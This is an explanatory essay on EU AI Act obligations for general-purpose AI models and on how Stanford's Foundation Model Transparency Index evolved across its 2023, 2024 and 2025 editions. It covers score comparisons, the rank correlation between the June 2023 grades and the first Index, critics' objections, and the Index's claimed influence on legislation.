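The duties for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), special rules cover models already on the market by then, which would include all ten that Stanford graded. Their providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

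On 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties began, the Commission released a voluntary Code of Practice. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is relevant only to models with systemic risk. Providers can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, and those that do not adopt it must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

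The European Commission published the template for the public summary on 24 July 2025, in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), only nine days before providers of new models needed it. The AI Accountability Lab's count of missing summaries showed that compliance has been patchy.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, partly because technical standards were late. The main delay is to the rules for high-risk AI systems, which now start to apply in December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment did not suspend or postpone the duties for general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes. It gave providers of generative AI systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 four more months to add machine-readable marks to their systems' output. That period ended on 2 December 2026,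 according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

For the first year, the Commission could not penalise a provider that ignored its duties. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Parliament draft had set €10 million or 2%. The AI Office has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for downstream firms to report a model's provider, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These channels could bring in evidence that is not in public documents.

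The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office's approach was very cooperative before August, but that it now expects providers to have their documentation ready. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

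*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details on recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed in response. It also summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They warned that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify them, for example on compute and evaluation results.

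## From the June grades to the Foundation Model Transparency Index

In June 2023, Bommasani and colleagues called their study "just the start of a broader initiative" to assess and improve the transparency of foundation model providers. That October, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, the four of them and four more researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton published the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Their paper on the Index cites the June study as an initial analysis of potential compliance with the draft Act and as an example of a more complex scoring scheme than the Index uses.

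### From twelve requirements to 100 questions

The Index has 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about what a company discloses. Bommasani and colleagues took them mainly from research on AI transparency, and also from public concerns about AI and earlier digital technologies. "Upstream" indicators cover the data, labour and computing that go into a model. "Model" indicators cover the model's properties, abilities and risks, and "downstream" indicators cover how the company distributes it and what happens when people use it.

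| | June 2023 grades | October 2023 Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the criteria | The Parliament draft | Mainly research on transparency |
| Criteria | 12 requirements | 100 indicators: 32 upstream, 33 model, 35 downstream |
| Scoring | 0 to 4 | Yes or no |
| Agreement between the two graders | Kappa 0.74 | Kappa 0.67 |
| Companies' chance to respond | After publication | Before publication |
| Organisations in only one study | EleutherAI, Aleph Alpha | Amazon, Inflection |

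With yes-or-no questions, graders don't have to decide whether a discussion of copyright deserves 2 points or 3. They still disagreed on 148 of the 1,000 scores. Their kappa was slightly lower than in June, but they weren't necessarily less careful. With only two possible scores, two graders will agree by chance more than half the time, and kappa discounts that agreement.

A more important improvement was letting companies see their scores, with the reasons and sources, before anyone else. They had two working weeks to object. All ten replied, and eight contested specific scores, an average of almost nine each. The researchers rejected most of these objections, and the eight companies gained an average of 1.25 points.

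The Index also covered subjects that the June study had left out, mainly data labour and downstream impact. Seven indicators concern the people who write or label training data, including who employs them, where they work and what they earn. Another seven concern a model's effects, such as how many people it affects and whether anyone it harms can seek redress. In June the researchers had urged lawmakers to make providers report how people use their models. The Index let them measure such reporting without waiting for a law. Companies earned only 17% of the available points for data labour and 11% for impact. None disclosed which market sectors or how many people its model affected.

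In exchange, the researchers gave up partial credit. They usually rounded up when a disclosure met about half of an indicator, so a thin answer could earn as much as a thorough one. The Index also doesn't claim to measure compliance. A 0 in June referred to a duty that a company might soon have had, even if the rubric matched that duty only loosely. In the Index, a company that gets a 0 for not publishing its data workers' wages has only failed to disclose something that the researchers think the public should know.

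### Why the two sets of scores differ

Eight providers appear in both studies. The table ranks them only against each other.

| Provider | June model | June score (of 48) | June rank | October model | October score (of 100) | October rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face / BigScience | BLOOM | 36 | 1 | BLOOMZ | 53 | 2 |
| Google | PaLM 2 | 27 | 2 | PaLM 2 | 40 | 5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 25 | 3 | GPT-4 | 48 | 3 |
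| Cohere | Command | 23 | 4 | Command | 34 | 7 |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 2 | 22 | 5 | Stable Diffusion 2 | 47 | 4 |
| Meta | LLaMA | 21 | 6 | Llama 2 | 54 | 1 |
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | 8 | 7 | Jurassic-2 | 25 | 8 |
| Anthropic | Claude | 7 | 8 | Claude 2 | 36 | 6 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. With $d$ as the difference between a provider's two ranks and $n$ as the number of providers,

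$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 50}{8 \times 63} \approx 0.40.$$

The relationship is fairly weak, and with only eight providers it could easily be due to chance. Meta's jump from sixth to first accounts for half of the sum of squared rank differences.

Some of the movement probably reflects real changes in disclosure. In June, Meta's LLaMA got 1 out of 4 for risks and 0 for testing. Meta had since replaced it with Llama 2, which satisfied more than half of the Index's indicators on risks and on mitigations. Anthropic published much more about Claude 2 than it had about Claude, including a model card (a standard summary of a model's properties). Hugging Face lost ground partly because the researchers graded BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM with further training. BLOOM had full marks for compute and energy in June, but BLOOMZ satisfied one of the seven compute indicators.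 Bommasani and colleagues point out that documentation for an original model may not be updated to cover a new version.

The other five providers had the same flagship model in both studies, and their order changed too. Stable Diffusion 2's scores show that the standard had changed. In June the model got full marks for compute, which required Stability AI to have published the model's size and the total number of training operations. In October it got 0 for each. Stability AI is unlikely to have withdrawn the figures in between. The Index required the size of every component of the model, and a more precise figure for training compute than any of the ten companies had given.

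The average score was 42% in June and 37% in October. Most of the difference comes from the change of companies, because Amazon and Inflection together scored lower in October than EleutherAI and Aleph Alpha had in June. The eight providers in both studies averaged 44% in June and 42% in October, but these averages don't show a trend either, since the questions and their weights differ. For example, data and compute made up 42% of the available points in June, while all the upstream indicators together made up 32% in October.

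Several of the June findings recurred in the Index. No company disclosed the copyright status of its training data well enough to earn the point. EleutherAI and BLOOM, the only two to earn any copyright points in June, were not included. Open developers again disclosed far more than closed ones about the resources used to build their models, satisfying 53% of the upstream indicators against 9%. Companies also continued to disclose more about what their models could do than about what could go wrong, earning 62% of the points for capabilities, 24% for risks and 26% for mitigations.

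### The 2024 and 2025 editions

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise after six months. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) was the third edition, published that December. Klyman joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores, and Bommasani reviewed his contributions.

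| Edition | Companies | Who gathered the information | Indicators | Mean | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers | Original | 37 | Meta, 54 | Amazon, 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies | Original | 58 | Hugging Face and partners, 85 | Adept, 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Companies for seven, researchers for six | Revised | 41 | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |

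In 2024 the researchers kept the 100 indicators and the standard for each, but asked companies to submit their own reports. They contacted 19 companies, and five did not take part, including Cohere and Inflection. The change in which companies were graded explains little of the rise in the mean score, because the eight companies in both editions improved by an average of 19 points, almost as much as the overall mean did.

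The new method raised scores largely by getting companies to publish more. Companies released previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the mean score. Without it, the mean would have been about 44. AI21 Labs gained 50 points for the same model, Jurassic-2, and published its first model card for that model during the process.

Some gains did not mean that a company had become more open about something important. The average for data labour rose from 17% to 50%, largely because more companies said that they used no outside data workers. The average among the other companies was 36%. OpenAI gained a single point, for explaining that it had withdrawn its tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate. Hugging Face gained 32 points, but this time the researchers graded StarCoder, a code-writing model from a different collaboration.

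Aleph Alpha's Luminous model came last in June 2023, with 5 points out of 48, but less than a year later the company was among the top three in the Index, with more than 70 points out of 100. About half of those points came from new information. For example, Aleph Alpha disclosed that it employed all its data workers directly, in Germany and under the protection of German law. It still refused outsiders access to its training data, saying that German copyright law required it to delete the data after use. The other half came from information that was already public. Some of this may have appeared after June, and some concerned matters that the June rubric did not cover, so the June grade was a poor guide to what the company could disclose.

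Companies also told the researchers why they withheld information. Some cited legal exposure over training data or the need to protect trade secrets, reasons similar to those suggested in the June study. Others did not have the information, or could not easily get lawyers, engineers and executives to agree on releasing it. Companies sometimes depended on a computing supplier for energy figures, a problem EleutherAI had raised about the draft Act.

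The fall from 58 to 41 in 2025 is harder to interpret. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that a company disclosed less. They added indicators on subjects such as water use, the cost of building a model and protection for whistleblowers. One new indicator covers how far a model's training data overlaps with the tests used to evaluate it, and no company disclosed this adequately.

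The researchers also changed how they treated companies that did not submit reports. Elon Musk's company xAI did not submit one in 2024, so they left it out of the average. In 2025 they scored it anyway, along with five other companies that had not prepared reports. They gathered the information themselves, with help from AI agents whose findings they checked. Without xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators, the 2025 mean would have been about 46. Mistral submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell by 37 points. Anthropic also submitted nothing in 2025, but its score fell by only 5 points.

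Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell from 75 to 66. Meta's score fell by 29 points, about half its total, even though the company had prepared its own report. There is evidence that some large developers became less transparent, but not enough to put a precise figure on the decline across the industry.

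IBM's score of 95 is better evidence that extensive disclosure is feasible than the researchers' hypothetical provider from June, which combined the best grades of BigScience and OpenAI, because IBM earned its score alone and with an open model. Open developers still scored higher on average in 2025, but publishing a model's weights no longer reliably indicated that a company would also explain how it had built the model. Among them, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged 30.

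### What critics said about the Index

The most detailed criticism appeared on EleutherAI's blog on 26 October 2023. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) argued that the Index measured how well a company documented a commercial product. The four critics had an interest in the outcome, since they had worked on BLOOMZ or belonged to institutions involved in it. They scored BLOOMZ at 85%, while the Index had given it 53%.

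The critics argued, in part, that the researchers had missed public information. For example, BLOOMZ got no point for naming the owner of its hardware, but the critics found the owner named in a paper linked from the model's documentation. The researchers switched to company reports in 2024, citing the risk of missing information as one reason, and this largely addressed the problem.

The critics also counted more than ten questions that made no sense for a research model that anyone can download. For example, Hugging Face cannot know which industries use BLOOMZ without monitoring its users. The Index team replied that a developer could earn points by stating that it did not store or sell user data. The EleutherAI critique called it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in advance everything that someone might later ask about. The 2025 edition partly meets this objection, because some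 of its questions about users cover only the distribution channels for which a developer has usage data.

The critics also objected that publishing both the weights and the training data was worth only 3 points out of 100. The Index team answered that open weights helped a developer on six indicators. But the published scores support the critics on this point, since GPT-4 earned five of those six points even though OpenAI had kept its weights secret. A researcher who wants to reproduce or inspect a model would weight the indicators very differently.

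Most broadly, the critics charged that the Index could become a "pay-to-win game", in which large companies hire staff to write documents that answer every question and change nothing else. Bommasani and colleagues had themselves warned that companies might game the Index by adding minor details or explaining why they would not share something, and that readers should not confuse transparency with responsibility. A company that disclosed paying data workers one cent an hour would earn the point for wages, while one that paid $20 an hour without disclosing it would not. They argued that disclosure is still a first step, since outsiders cannot judge a practice they do not know about, and that people should use the Index alongside other measures of a company's conduct.

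Later results partly support the critics. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored much higher if they prepared their own reports and engaged more with the researchers, and concluded that scores depended considerably on effort. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, as one would expect if the Index rewards good product documentation. But business customers may also want more transparency than consumers do. In 2024 some companies said they had taken part because their customers had asked for it.

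### The claimed effect on legislation

According to Wan and colleagues, the 2023 Index "was incorporated into" the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and the Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress. They make this claim in one sentence, without naming a provision in either text.

The claim of incorporation is too strong for the EU. Parliament had adopted its requirements on data sources, compute, energy and evaluations four months before the Index appeared, so their presence in the final Act is no evidence of the Index's influence. The Index's additions are a better test. In October 2023 the Index suggested that lawmakers might notice that the draft did not adequately cover data labour and downstream impact, but the final Act does not require companies to publish their data workers' wages or the number of people their models affect. Stanford CRFM described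 contact with EU legislators, which makes some influence plausible.

The US bill's title resembles the Index's, which suggests a connection but does not show what the bill's drafters took from the Index. Bommasani and colleagues were more careful in the 2024 edition, welcoming the disclosure requirements in the EU Act and the US bill without crediting the Index for either.
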